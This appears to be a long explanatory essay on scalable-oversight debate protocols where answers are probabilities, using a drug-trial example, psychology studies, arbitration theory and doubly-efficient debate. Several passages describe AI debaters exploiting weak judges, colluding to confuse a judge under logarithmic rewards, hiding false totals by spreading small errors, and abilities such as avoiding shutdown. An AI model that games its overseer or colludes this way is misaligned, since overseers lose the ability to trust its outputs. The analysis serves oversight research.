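In one study in *Communicating Risk in Intelligence Forecasts*, Dieckmann (2007) had 87 people each read four invented intelligence reports about possible terrorist attacks. All four reports summarized the evidence in a narrative, and three also gave a probability of 1%, 5% or 10%. Readers then rated the chance of an attack from 0 to 100%. By a measure that discounts extreme answers, the typical rating was about 25% with the narrative alone and about 5%, 7% and 15% with the probabilities added, so readers did take some notice of them. But enough people gave very high ratings to raise the plain averages for those three reports to 22%, 24% and 26%. Only 39% of readers put the three forecasts in the right order, and about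 a third didn't rate the 10% attack as more likely than the 1% attack.

Readers' judgments of how credible and coherent the story was affected their ratings about twice as much as the stated probability did (1.06 against 0.54 on Dieckmann's measure of effect size). This comparison is slightly biased against the stated probability. Dieckmann varied the probabilities but only asked readers what they thought of the stories, and readers who already believed in the attack may have rated its story more highly for that reason. The probabilities also covered a narrow range, whereas a debate between 40% and 70% gives the judge a bigger difference to notice.

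Readers in this position can easily count evidence twice. If the analyst reached 5% by weighing the evidence in the story, a reader who raises that number because the story is convincing has used the same evidence again. A debate judge is given two conflicting numbers, so the judge can't just accept the stated number and has to look at the stories. However, coherence is a poor guide to probability. Each detail that A adds about how pelacarsen protects the arteries may make the account more coherent, but the account can't be more probable with the detail than without it, because more has to be true.

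People differ a lot in how they weigh a stated probability against a story. Dieckmann, Slovic and Peters (2009), in *The Use of Narrative Evidence and Explicit Likelihood by Decisionmakers*, found that everyone could use a stated probability when it came without a story. When it came with one, more numerate people relied more on the probability, and less numerate people relied more on the story. General education doesn't seem to be enough to prevent this. According to slides from Decision Research, an institute in Oregon, 91% of the 58 people in one sample were graduate students, and the less numerate among them were still insensitive to whether the forecast was 1%, 5% or 10%. A numeracy test would therefore be a better way to choose judges for debates about probabilities than level of education.

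### Advisers who sound sure

Confidence persuades partly because it is often informative. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (2018) studied pairs of people in which one held stronger evidence than the other. The better-informed person was first to suggest an answer almost three times as often as their partner. Suggesting an answer first was persuasive even when the evidence was weak. The results were similar face to face and by computer, which suggests that confidence comes across mainly in words rather than tone or gesture. Holding a debate in writing therefore does little to reduce its influence. Debaters with weak evidence have a motive to answer first and sound certain, so confidence may be a much weaker sign of good evidence in a debate than in ordinary conversation.

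There is less evidence on confident AI advice. In *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice* (2026), people answered 45% of questions correctly when an AI gave wrong advice with low confidence, and 40% when it gave wrong advice with high confidence. They were also surer of their own answers when the wrong advice was given with high confidence. However, the low-confidence and high-confidence advice covered different questions, and the test of whether confidence changed the effect of the advice fell just short of significance (p = .066).

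People trust an adviser less when they learn of the adviser's errors. *Children's understanding of when a person's confidence and hesitancy is a cue* notes that a history of overconfidence can become a sign of incompetence, and cites an argument by Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun that calibration is a better guide to credibility than confidence. But to use calibration, a judge needs a record of the adviser's past answers and has to apply it properly.

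Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, provided such a record under nearly ideal conditions. Their 89 participants watched moving dots, judged the direction of movement and stated how confident they were. They then saw an artificial adviser's judgment and confidence, gave a final answer, and were told the correct one. Each participant worked with seven advisers, for 54 rounds each. One adviser was as accurate as the participant but 20 points more confident, and another was equally accurate but 20 points less confident. Participants learned to treat the advisers differently and usually gained from it. But they gave too much weight to their own judgments, and often failed to apply what they knew about an adviser to a particular answer. These errors persisted in a second experiment, where participants were told each adviser's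 characteristics outright.

The loss was especially large with the better advisers, which is discouraging because debate is meant for cases where the debaters know more than the judge. Judges of forecasts also get much less feedback. If a debater says 90% when 70% is right, over 54 questions the event will fail to happen about 16 times instead of the expected five, and an attentive judge would notice. The pelacarsen trial, by contrast, gave one result after seven years.

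### Experts on risk in court

Irving and colleagues consider the courts a useful analogy for debate because experts there explain technical matters to jurors who know nothing about them. Some court decisions depend on a probability. By 2013, twenty American states and the federal government could confine a sexual offender after a prison sentence ended if, among other conditions, the person was likely enough to offend again. Experts in these hearings commonly use an actuarial instrument, a formula that uses data on earlier offenders to estimate risk from facts about the current one.

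The way a probability is expressed affects even specialists' judgments. In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication* (Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor, 2000), 409 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists read case summaries of psychiatric patients and judged how likely each patient was to harm someone within six months of leaving hospital. They gave lower probabilities when the answer scale had more room for small ones, and instruction in making such judgments didn't remove the effect. *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making* (Slovic, Peters and colleagues, 2005) reports that clinicians were also influenced by the wording of another expert's estimate. When told that 20 out of every 100 patients like Mr. Jones would commit an act of violence, 41% refused to discharge him, compared with 21% when told that patients like him had a 20% chance of doing so. The first wording brought to mind frightening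 images of violent patients, while the second suggested one person who would probably harm nobody.

Debaters could easily exploit this. Both statements are true and mean the same thing, so the opponent has no error to expose. The opponent can restate the risk in the other form, but the judge will already have seen the frightening picture.

Jurors also respond unevenly to changes in an estimate. Scurich and Krauss (2013), in *The Effect of Adjusted Actuarial Risk Assessment on Mock-Jurors’ Decisions*, staged a hearing in which an expert sometimes raised or lowered the actuarial estimate based on clinical judgment, without giving any reason. An upward adjustment led more mock jurors to vote for confinement, but a downward adjustment didn't lead fewer to do so. In the appeal cases they reviewed, experts had always adjusted upward. They also cite a study of 100 real assessments in which clinicians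 adjusted nearly a third, often in the wrong direction, and made the predictions less accurate.

Scurich and Krauss attribute the result to motivated reasoning, in which people accept information that suits the conclusion they want. Jurors who voted for confinement thought highly of the assessment when it showed high risk and poorly of it when it showed low risk, although its substance was the same. But this pattern could also arise without motivated reasoning, because jurors who vote for confinement after hearing a low estimate are likely to be those who distrusted it, whatever verdict they wanted. A verdict also does not directly show how high a juror thinks the risk is, since a juror may accept that the risk has fallen and still think it too high for release.

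Some jurors may hardly use actuarial estimates. *‘He seems odd’* (2021) reports that, in earlier research, both mock and real jurors gave them little weight when deciding whether to confine someone.

DNA evidence gives a simple example of the base-rate problem. Suppose a DNA profile from a crime scene would match one unrelated person in a million, the police find a matching man by searching a database, and nothing else connects him to the crime. If ten million people could equally well have left the sample, about ten others would match by chance, and the probability that he left it is about 1 in 11, or 9%. A juror who commits the prosecutor's fallacy, taking "one in a million" as the chance that somebody else left the sample, will be almost certain of his guilt. The defence expert can accept the laboratory's figure and answer this mistake by telling the jury how many other people could have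 left the sample. If other evidence had reduced the possible sources to 100 people, the same match would make it more than 99.9% probable that the man left the sample.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. It published the findings the next year in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. The eleven sceptics were nine "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting, and two experts in relevant fields. The other eleven participants were experts worried about AI, referred by staff of the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism community. For eight weeks they all read,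 discussed and held video calls. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. In terms of the ten-clue example, the sceptics raised their odds by a factor of 1.2, which is less than one clue, and the concerned group lowered theirs by slightly more than one clue. The gap between the medians shrank from about 22 independent clues to about 20. Not all of this narrowing came from the arguments, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they had done so because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

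Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. Their main disagreement wasn't about the next few years either. The organisers asked participants to find "cruxes", questions that would mostly be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether organisations that test AI models, such as METR, would find dangerous abilities like replicating without human help and avoiding shutdown. The organisers expected the answer to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

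The groups disagreed less about the longer term. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30% to a wider range of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. Much of the dispute about 2100 was therefore about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

This disagreement rested on two reference classes with very different base rates. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from cases in which the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Neither group could show the other that its choice was wrong. The concerned participants were also readier to trust theoretical arguments with many logical steps. If ten steps must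 all hold and each has an independent 95% chance of holding, the conclusion has only a 60% chance, so some distrust of long arguments is reasonable, but that alone can't bring an estimate down from 20% to 0.12%.

The participants weren't neutral judges, because the organisers had chosen them for their opposing views. People who have already taken a public or professional position may be hard to persuade. Scientists who work with their opponents also report mixed results. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025), about 34% said that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% said that nobody's had, and 41% called it complicated. A judge with no stake might change their mind more, but would still have to choose a starting point. On this question, that choice made far more difference than eight weeks of argument.

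The Institute's study has since appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025), *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. The Institute had earlier run a larger tournament on similar questions, which has a few early results. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up in September 2025 found that superforecasters and domain experts had both badly underestimated progress in AI. The superforecasters had given a probability of 9.7% to benchmark results that had happened by then. This is a reason to trust the sceptics' short-term forecasts less, but it is weak evidence about who is right about 2100, because most of that disagreement didn't depend on what happens before 2030.

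## What the judge is asked to report, and what the debaters gain by it

Suppose a judge makes none of these mistakes and concludes that pelacarsen has a 70% chance of protecting patients' hearts, which is also the target probability. The form of the judge's verdict still determines what the debaters are rewarded for. The judge could name a winner between "yes" and "no", report 70%, or say which of two stated probabilities is closer to 70%.

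### A winner between yes and no

Here A argues that the drug will work and B that it won't. A good judge picks A, because yes is more likely than no. But the judge would pick A at 51%, 70% or 99%, so A's reward is the same in all three cases, and the verdict shows only that the judge's probability was above 50%. If A has exaggerated and pushed the judge to 99%, the most useful thing B could do is bring the judge back to 70%, but B gains nothing by doing so. B gains only by getting the judge below 50%, which the evidence doesn't support.

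On an ordinary factual question, the debater with the wrong answer usually has to say something false eventually, and Irving and colleagues hoped that the opponent would expose it. In this debate, B can defend "no" using only true statements, for example by citing drugs that improved a blood measurement but prevented no heart attacks. A can do the same for "yes". Neither flat answer is right, so it is hard to say which debater is honest.

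Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, study a judge whose debaters can cite only true examples. In their example, the judge is a politician who wants to know whether increases in the minimum wage have usually coincided with higher or lower productivity. Of 40 past increases, 32 support one economist and 8 support the other. The politician has time to check only four cases from each, and both can easily find four. But the politician can announce an arbitrary preference in advance, such as for countries with seven letters in their names, and the economist with more cases is more likely to satisfy it. There are 35,960 ways to choose four cases from 32 and only 70 to choose four from 8. With a suitable random preference, the better-supported side therefore wins at least 99.99% of the time, provided each economist knows which cases the other has.

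That is a very accurate yes or no, but it isn't a number. A cruder rule in the same family does better here. Suppose 28 of the 40 cases favour A. The judge ranks all the cases at random and announces the ranking, then each debater submits one case and the higher-ranked case wins. The top case belongs to A with probability 28/40, so A wins 70% of the time. Heckett and Conitzer would count B's wins as errors, but those wins make A's average reward equal to A's share of the evidence. The rule only works if all the cases count equally, and pieces of evidence about a new drug do not.

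### A credence that sets the reward

The judge can produce the same average reward without a lottery by reporting 70% and giving A a reward of 0.70 and B a reward of 0.30. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) used this rule with an AI judge in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*. In the basic version of their experiment, the judge often stayed near 50%, which gives both debaters about the same reward however well they argue.

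The reward can also be the logarithm of the credence, which changes the incentives considerably:

| Judge's credence in "yes" | Winner takes all (A / B) | Credence (A / B) | Log of credence (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1 / 0 | 0.51 / 0.49 | −0.67 / −0.71 |
| 70% | 1 / 0 | 0.70 / 0.30 | −0.36 / −1.20 |
| 99% | 1 / 0 | 0.99 / 0.01 | −0.01 / −4.61 |

B now has a reason to correct a judge who has reached 99%. Bringing the judge back to 70% earns B 0.29 under the plain rule and 3.41 under the logarithmic one. But under the logarithmic rule, the game is no longer zero-sum. The debaters' combined reward is highest when the judge is at 50%, so two copies of the same model could increase it by leaving the judge confused.

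*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) offers some evidence that graded rewards train better debaters. Models trained on the judge's confidence, or on its logarithm, significantly outperformed a model trained only on which speech the judge preferred. However, those debates had a correct side, so more confidence in that side was always an improvement.

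In the pelacarsen debate, A earns more by pushing the judge towards 100% and B by pushing towards 0%, so neither wants the judge to stop at 70%. The judge will get there only if they hear enough from both debaters and weigh it properly. Suppose the judge starts at even odds and A has the ten independent clues from the earlier example, each of which multiplies the odds by 1.3. B has one strong clue that divides them by 5.9. After the judge hears every clue, the odds are 13.8 / 5.9, or about 2.3 to 1, which is 70%. If the debate ends when the judge has heard B's clue but only three of A's, the odds are 2.2 / 5.9 and the judge is at 27%, even though every statement was true and the judge combined them correctly. To do better, the judge would have to guess how much A had left unsaid.

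A judge with no stake in the answer has no reason to misreport, and scoring the report against the later outcome with a proper scoring rule rewards honesty. But a judge can gain by misreporting when the report also triggers a decision the judge cares about. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) analyses this problem for AI agents seeking permission to act, and the same arithmetic applies to a judge. Suppose a company should fund a follow-up trial if the chance of success is at least 50%, and the judge wants the trial funded enough to accept a Brier score 0.04 worse. Reporting *q* while believing *p* worsens the score by (*q* − *p*)² on average, so a judge who believes 50% will report as high as 70% if that is what it takes to get the trial funded, since 0.2² = 0.04.

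Lovén and Tarkoma show that the company can allow for this by setting the threshold at 70%. Judges who believe 50% or more will report at least 70%, and the others won't find it worthwhile to do so, so the company funds exactly the right trials. But a report of 70% could then reflect any belief between 50% and 70%, which makes it useless to someone who wants the probability and not just the decision.

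Scoring also fails if the judge's report influences the result used to score it. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) explicitly assumes no such influence in its proof that proper scoring keeps advisers honest. If a judge's low number leads the company to abandon a trial, and the company records the trial as a failure, the judge gets a good score for a forecast that may have been bad.

### Market making

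In the credence game, each debater always gains by moving the judge toward the same end of the scale. *AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) proposes a variant that removes this fixed incentive. One model, the predictor, estimates the judge's final credence. Another, the trader, then makes whatever argument will move the judge furthest from that estimate, in either direction. The predictor sees the argument and revises its estimate, and the two continue until the estimate stops changing. If the predictor estimates 90% and a good objection would bring the judge down to 75%, the trader gets a reward of about 0.15 for raising it. If the predictor estimates 50%, the trader has a reason to argue for the drug instead. After training, developers keep the predictor and discard the trader.

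The name comes from an analogy with a prediction market, where people trade shares that pay out if an event happens. Someone who could change the probability of the event would profit by buying shares and then changing it. If the price is stable even with such people in the market, it must already reflect everything they could do. In Hubinger's scheme, the estimate plays the role of the price and arguments change it, so it is stable when no further argument would shift it. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) develops the idea for groups of language models that buy and sell claims until prices settle.

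This suits answers like 70%, because the output is a number and nobody gains just from making it extreme. But the number is a forecast of the judge's opinion, so if a vivid story about arteries would leave the judge at 85% and no reply would undo it, the predictor should output 85%. Hubinger accepts that people may find false arguments more convincing than true ones. He hopes to limit the problem by letting the trader question and inspect earlier versions of itself, so that it can profit by exposing its own lies. The trader must also be myopic, meaning that it tries to maximize its reward at each step and ignores later steps. Otherwise it might release its information in tiny pieces to collect more rewards.

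A reader of the market-making proposal objected that it requires more of the judge than debate does. If the question is the sum of *N* numbers and the judge can check only one small sum at a time, two debaters need on the order of log *N* steps, because each step halves the part of the list in dispute. In market making, the judge has to reach the total from the arguments themselves, which takes about *N* steps. The trader could shorten this by quoting the predictor's answers to smaller sums, but the judge would then be relying on figures nobody had shown to be right.

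The estimate may also take a long time to settle. Suppose somebody tosses 100 coins and the trader reveals them one at a time, while the judge estimates the total number of heads by counting the heads revealed so far and adding half the number of coins still hidden. Every coin shifts the estimate by half a head, so the trader can keep earning until the coins run out. Evidence about a drug often comes as many small facts like these, and if the process stops early, the result will be whatever estimate the judge had reached by then.

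### Should the judge just be honest?

So far the judge has reported an honest belief. In 2020 researchers argued over whether having the judge do this would be a good way to train debaters.

There are objections to rewarding debaters according to the judge's honest probability both early and late in training. Early on, debaters are still bad at arguing. Suppose A makes a false claim and B exposes it but has no good evidence of their own. An honest judge has learned very little about the question and stays near 50%, so B gets almost no reward for a skill that debate depends on. Later, a well-trained first speaker who may choose any answer will choose the best one. The judge comes to expect this and gives the second speaker's objections little weight, even when they are correct. Trusting neither debater doesn't help, because the judge can't check most claims in a debate on a hard question alone.

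Some replies still have the judge report honestly but change the debate's set-up. Debaters can learn from records of human debates before they compete, so early verdicts are not their only guidance. Organisers can also assign the two sides of a yes-or-no question at random, so the judge has no reason to favour whoever speaks first.

Another reply is to change the judge's instructions. If one debater challenges a statement, the two debate that statement alone, with less time, and the judge rules on the result. If nobody challenges it, the judge assumes that the debater who made it could have defended it in the time remaining. When no time remains, the judge relies on their own best guess. This gives the debaters a reason to break large claims into smaller ones that can survive a challenge. The OpenAI experiments that Barnes and colleagues described used rules like these.

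For probabilities, I expect the honest judge to do comparatively well. Deciding everything on one disputed statement is the one-flaw rule again, and it would let B win by refuting one clue out of ten. An honest judge would lower the credence from 93% to 91%, and B would earn the 0.02 that the refutation was worth. In practice, though, a judge who rounds to the nearest 10% would report 90% before and after the refutation, and B would earn nothing. Assuming that an unchallenged clue is defensible doesn't help either, because A's clues may all be true and still come from a single source.

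The judge's trust in the debaters matters in experiments too. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested five pairs of AI debaters and weaker AI judges on code and logic puzzles, and debate beat consultancy in three. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to check. In the other two, judges checked much less once a critic had spoken, and treated its disagreement as evidence in itself. A judge of the pelacarsen debate can check that an earlier trial took place and what it found, but has no similar way to check how much weight that trial should get.

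Researchers have since trained models by debate, with better results than the critics of 2020 might have expected. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes work by Wells and colleagues in which training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, although the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that debate reduced this kind of exploitation, and that most of the benefit appeared only as training went on.

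### The closer of two numbers

Under the remaining verdict, each debater states a probability and the judge picks the one closer to the judge's own estimate. A judge who thinks the chance is 58% picks A's 70%, which is 12 points away, over B's 40%, which is 18 points away.

If the debaters care only about winning and can't change the judge's mind, this rule rewards them for predicting the judge's estimate, not for being accurate. They don't know exactly what that estimate will be, so let *F*(*x*) be the probability, as they see it, that it falls below *x*. If one debater names *a* and the other names a larger number *b*, the lower number wins whenever the estimate falls below the midpoint, which has probability *F*((*a* + *b*)/2). Raising *a* raises the midpoint, so the lower debater gains by moving up. By the same reasoning, the higher debater gains by moving down. If they meet anywhere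 except the median of the judge's possible estimates, either can take a small step towards the median and win more than half the time. The only stable outcome is for both to name the median, where neither has a reason to move.

The median can be far from the target. Suppose both debaters know the target is 70%, but the judge tends to be cautious, so they expect an estimate around 60%, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points. If one debater honestly says 70%, the other can say 69% and win whenever the judge's estimate is below 69.5%, which happens 83% of the time. The first debater then does better by dropping to 68%, and the undercutting continues until both say 60% and neither has a reason to say 70%.

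Argument changes this to the extent that it changes the judge's estimate. Both debaters will want to name the number they expect the judge's median estimate to reach, whether they expect evidence to bring it to 70% or a misleading story to bring it to 85%. The rule, like market making, is therefore only as good as the judge's response to argument. Also, once two debaters have named the same number, they have nothing left to argue about, so the judge may never hear the evidence that would have changed the judge's estimate.

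If the debaters' numbers differ, the judge is again choosing between two answers. When A argues for 70% and B for 40%, the result depends only on whether the judge ends above or below the midpoint, 55%. B gains by moving the judge from 58% to 54%, but gains nothing by moving an overconfident judge from 90% to 70%.

Labour negotiators have used a similar procedure for decades. In final-offer arbitration, an employer and a union each submit a wage, and the arbitrator must choose the one closer to what they consider fair. American public employers and professional baseball use it. Its designers hoped that fear of losing would bring the two offers closer together. But a union wants a high wage as well as a win, which changes the result.

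Suppose the union raises its demand slightly. It gets more money when it wins, but it wins less often, and each time the higher demand turns a win into a loss, it loses the whole gap between the offers. The employer faces the same tradeoff when it lowers its offer. Trainor's *Final-Offer Arbitration* shows that when neither side can gain by changing its offer, the midpoint of the offers is the arbitrator's median and the gap between them is 1/*f*, where *f* is the probability density at the median. For a normal distribution, the gap is √(2π), or about 2.5, standard deviations.

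Brams and Merrill (1983), in *Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration*, found that the offers stay at least two standard deviations apart for most common distributions, and concluded that the procedure may not achieve its purpose. Farber (1980), in *An Analysis of Final-Offer Arbitration*, showed that the gap widens as the parties become less certain about the arbitrator, and that the party more afraid of risk makes the more reasonable offer and wins more often.

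Debaters would behave like this if part of their reward depended on the number the judge adopted, for instance because one was assigned to defend high estimates and the other low ones. With the cautious judge above, they would name about 47.5% and 72.5%. They would still have plenty to argue about, but the judge would have to adopt a number 12.5 points from the median estimate. A more cautious debater would also win more often without knowing more about the drug.

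*Binding Versus Final-Offer Arbitration* proposes a remedy in which the arbitrator imposes the settlement they consider fair unless it lies between the two offers or the offers have met or crossed, in which case they choose one of the offers. Under some conditions on the distribution, both sides then converge on its median. This counts as success in a wage dispute, where the arbitrator's idea of fairness is the standard, but it would bring back the original problem in a debate, where the standard is the evidence and the judge may be wrong about it.

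### Measuring whether a protocol favours the truth

Comparing these verdicts requires a measure of how well each one rewards the better answer. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) propose one, the agent score difference, in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*. They run a protocol once with an AI arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for the false one, and record the judge's credence in the AI's answer each time. The agent score difference is the logarithm of the first credence minus the logarithm of the second. If the judge gives 0.8 to the true answer in the first run and 0.6 to the false one in the second, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The credences needn't add up to 1, because they come from separate runs.

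Judge accuracy can be misleading here. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when free to choose which answer to defend, argued for the correct one on more than 90% of a sample of school mathematics problems, so a judge who believed whatever it said would be right most of the time. But the AI would have scored just as well by defending a wrong answer, because this judge would assign probability 1 to either. The agent score difference, which compares those two scores, is therefore log 1 − log 1 = 0. In a small test with 100 questions, debate scored higher than the alternatives, and consultancy did worse than letting the judge decide alone.

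The measure assumes that one answer is true, so it fails when the best answer is a probability such as 70%. If "yes" counts as the true answer, a debate that correctly leaves the judge at 70% scores log 0.7 − log 0.3, or 0.85. A worse debate that drives the judge to 99% scores 4.60, more than five times as much.

To repair it, researchers would have to compare numbers instead of answers. They would need questions with a known target probability, and would measure how much a debater earns by defending the target rather than another number. Suppose the debater whose number is closer to the judge's estimate wins. The target is 70%, the opponent says 65%, and the judge's estimate is again centred on 60% with a standard deviation of 10 points. A debater who says 70% wins 23% of the time, and one who says 60% wins 60% of the time. The difference between the logarithms of these win rates is −0.97,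 so a debater does better by defending the wrong number. If the arguments move the centre of the judge's estimates to 70%, the two win rates swap and the difference becomes +0.97.

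## Debate protocols in which the debaters state probabilities

In one protocol, each debater states a single probability for the whole question, and the judge picks the one they think is closer to the true probability. The judge can compare these numbers only with their own estimate. Theorists have also designed debates in which one side assigns a probability to every part of an argument, and the dispute narrows to one of those probabilities.

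### A probability for every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) tries to fix two weaknesses of the original debate theory, in which an honest debater might need unlimited computing power and the judge always gives the same answer to the same question. In the paper's version, the honest debater needs not much more computing power than the task itself takes, even against an opponent with no limits. The paper also treats human judgment as noisy, so a person answers yes to each question with some probability.

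The debate concerns a plan, which is a list of written instructions. Some steps are mechanical and others need a human judgment, and each step produces a yes or a no. Debater A claims that carrying out the plan would end in yes at least two times in three, and B disputes this. They go through the plan one step at a time:

1. A states the probability that the step comes out yes, given the earlier results it depends on.
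2. The debaters flip a coin together. Each names a random number between 0 and 1 without knowing the other's, and they add the two and drop any whole number. If A names 0.62 and B names 0.85, the sum is 1.47 and the result is 0.47.
3. The step comes out yes if the result is no higher than A's probability. With a stated probability of 0.75, a result of 0.47 means yes.
4. B lets the debate continue, or stops it and disputes A's number for this step.

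Neither debater can rig the coin alone, because the sum is random as long as one of the two numbers is. If B stops the debate, the judge puts the disputed question to many human raters and compares the share who say yes with the probability A stated. A wins if the two are close enough, and otherwise B wins. If B never stops it, the result of the last step becomes the verdict. The judge therefore checks at most one step, however long the plan is.

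Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a guarantee for each side. If the plan would end in yes more than two times in three, an honest A wins a yes verdict with a probability of at least 3/5, whatever B does. If it would end in yes less than one time in three, an honest B keeps the probability of a yes verdict to 2/5 or less, whatever A does. A single debate is weak evidence, but organisers can repeat it and take the majority verdict. If each debate has a 3/5 chance of giving the right verdict, the majority of about 130 debates is right 99% of the time. There is no guarantee for plans that would end in yes between one third and two thirds of the time.

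Telling 70% from 99% by verdicts alone requires the share of yes verdicts over many debates, because each verdict is only yes or no. The inequalities in the proof imply that if the plan would end in yes 70% of the time and both debaters are honest, between about 67% and 74% of debates will end in yes.

The guarantees also depend on how sensitive the plan is to small changes in the raters' answers. A plan is *K*-Lipschitz if changing the probability of a yes on every question by at most some amount changes the probability of the final answer by at most *K* times that amount. If the plan is to pick one study at random and adopt the raters' opinion of it, *K* is 1. If the final answer is yes only when raters approve all ten steps, *K* can be as high as 10. When nearly everyone approves each step, one extra percentage point of disapproval at every step lowers the final probability by about ten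 points. Without a limit on *K*, A could reach a false conclusion by misstating every probability so slightly that no single number would look wrong.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher plans to find the relevant studies, drop any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks, and combine the results statistically. Deciding whether a flaw is clear requires judgment. Suppose debater A drops a study and states a probability of 3/4 that a person would call it flawed, and debater B stops the debate there. Raters then look at the study, and A wins if about three quarters of them call it flawed.

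A can lose this dispute by giving too cautious a number. If 95% of the raters call the study flawed, B wins because A's number was wrong, even though A was right to drop the study.

### What the raters' answers measure

The 3/4 is the share of people who say yes, not the chance that the study reached a false result, which can't be worked out from the raters' answers. The share may be exactly what the caffeine researcher needs, because the plan leaves the definition of a clear flaw to human judgment, but it would be the wrong quantity in the pelacarsen debate.

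Suppose A states 70% for the step "will the drug protect patients' hearts?", B disputes it, and the judge asks several hundred cardiologists for a yes or a no, then compares A's number with the share who say yes. If the cardiologists all agree with the 70%, they will all say yes, so A will lose despite stating the correct probability and would have won by stating 100%. If they all put the chance at 45%, they will all say no, and the share will be zero. When raters agree with one another, training on such disputes would therefore teach A to report numbers near 0% or 100%.

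The share of raters who answer yes can replace the target probability only if the two are equal for every question that debater B might dispute. One way to bring them closer is to ask each rater for a credence and have a computer answer yes with that probability. The share of yes answers then estimates the raters' average credence. But that average equals the target only if the raters have the debaters' evidence and their mistakes cancel out, which won't happen if they all misread the evidence in the same way.

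Another way is to sample real outcomes instead of people. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorem allows this, since it covers answers that come from data or observations. The question at one step could be whether a phase 3 trial, drawn at random from a list, succeeded. A's number would then be a base rate, and sampling would check it against a real frequency. The debaters would still have to agree on the list, which is the reference class problem again. The judge also can't sample pelacarsen's own trial, because the theorem requires independent answers and that trial has only one result, which all 740 lookups would return.

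UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has sketched a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, for an AI trained by debate. The sketch makes it a separate assumption that human answers reward correct answers reliably enough, and it excludes questions that involve value judgments. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, considers debates in which A can win only with an argument that would survive errors in a small fraction ε of the human answers. Wei Dai, a commenter, asked how anyone could measure ε for questions that have no known answers. Forecasts have this problem permanently, because even the outcome doesn't reveal what the probability was.

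### How many raters a check takes

The published protocol needs about 20 million answers to settle one dispute when *K* = 1, and about two billion when *K* = 10. Brown-Cohen and colleagues set *d* = 150*K*, let A's number differ from the measured share by less than 1/(4*d*), and have the judge collect 192*d*² ln 100 answers. With *K* = 1, *d* is 150, so the tolerance is 1/600, or a sixth of a percentage point, and the judge needs 192 × 22,500 × 4.605 answers.

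The theorem's main achievement is that these numbers depend on *K* and not directly on the length of the plan. A plan with a million steps needs no more answers than a plan with a thousand steps if *K* is the same. But *K* often grows with length, and the method saves work only if *K* grows more slowly than the square root of the number of steps. Some ordinary plans fail this condition. For example, if the final answer is a majority vote over questions on which raters split evenly, *K* grows in proportion to that square root and is about 8 with 101 questions.

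The proof requires so many answers partly because it uses a loose inequality. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives the same reliability with about 3.3 million answers. That number is still large because the tolerance is tiny.

A judge who wants only a rough check needs far fewer raters. By Hoeffding's inequality, the share among *n* independent raters falls within *s* of the true share with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−2*ns*²). For a margin of 5 points and 95% confidence, *n* = ln 40 / (2 × 0.05²), or about 740. That would be enough to settle the caffeine dispute against A if the true share were 60% instead of 75%. It wouldn't be enough for a sensitive plan, because if *K* is 5, errors of 5 points at every step can move the final probability by 25 points, such as from 33% to 58%.

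A model trained to predict how the raters would answer could supply 20 million answers cheaply, but the judge would then be measuring the model's predictions of people's answers.

The theorem's published constants aren't final. Irving's version for Lean, a program that checks proofs, has different constants, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers, "if unsure, trust the formalized constants". The rules also differ slightly in the code Irving posted in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* (2023), where B accepts or rejects A's number before the coin flip and a trusted source of randomness replaces the joint flip. According to the notes to the code, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the Lean proof establishes that the protocol is correct and, in measuring the resources the protocol uses, counts only the questions put to the raters.

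### Small errors in every part

Barnes and colleagues had already described how a dishonest debater can hide a false total by spreading the error thinly. In the prime-counting debate described earlier, Bob wins because he can tell which half of the range has the wrong count. Barnes and colleagues suppose instead that the debaters know the exact total for the whole range, perhaps from a theorem, but can count exactly only in short intervals. For longer intervals, they have a rule of thumb that is right on average but imprecise.

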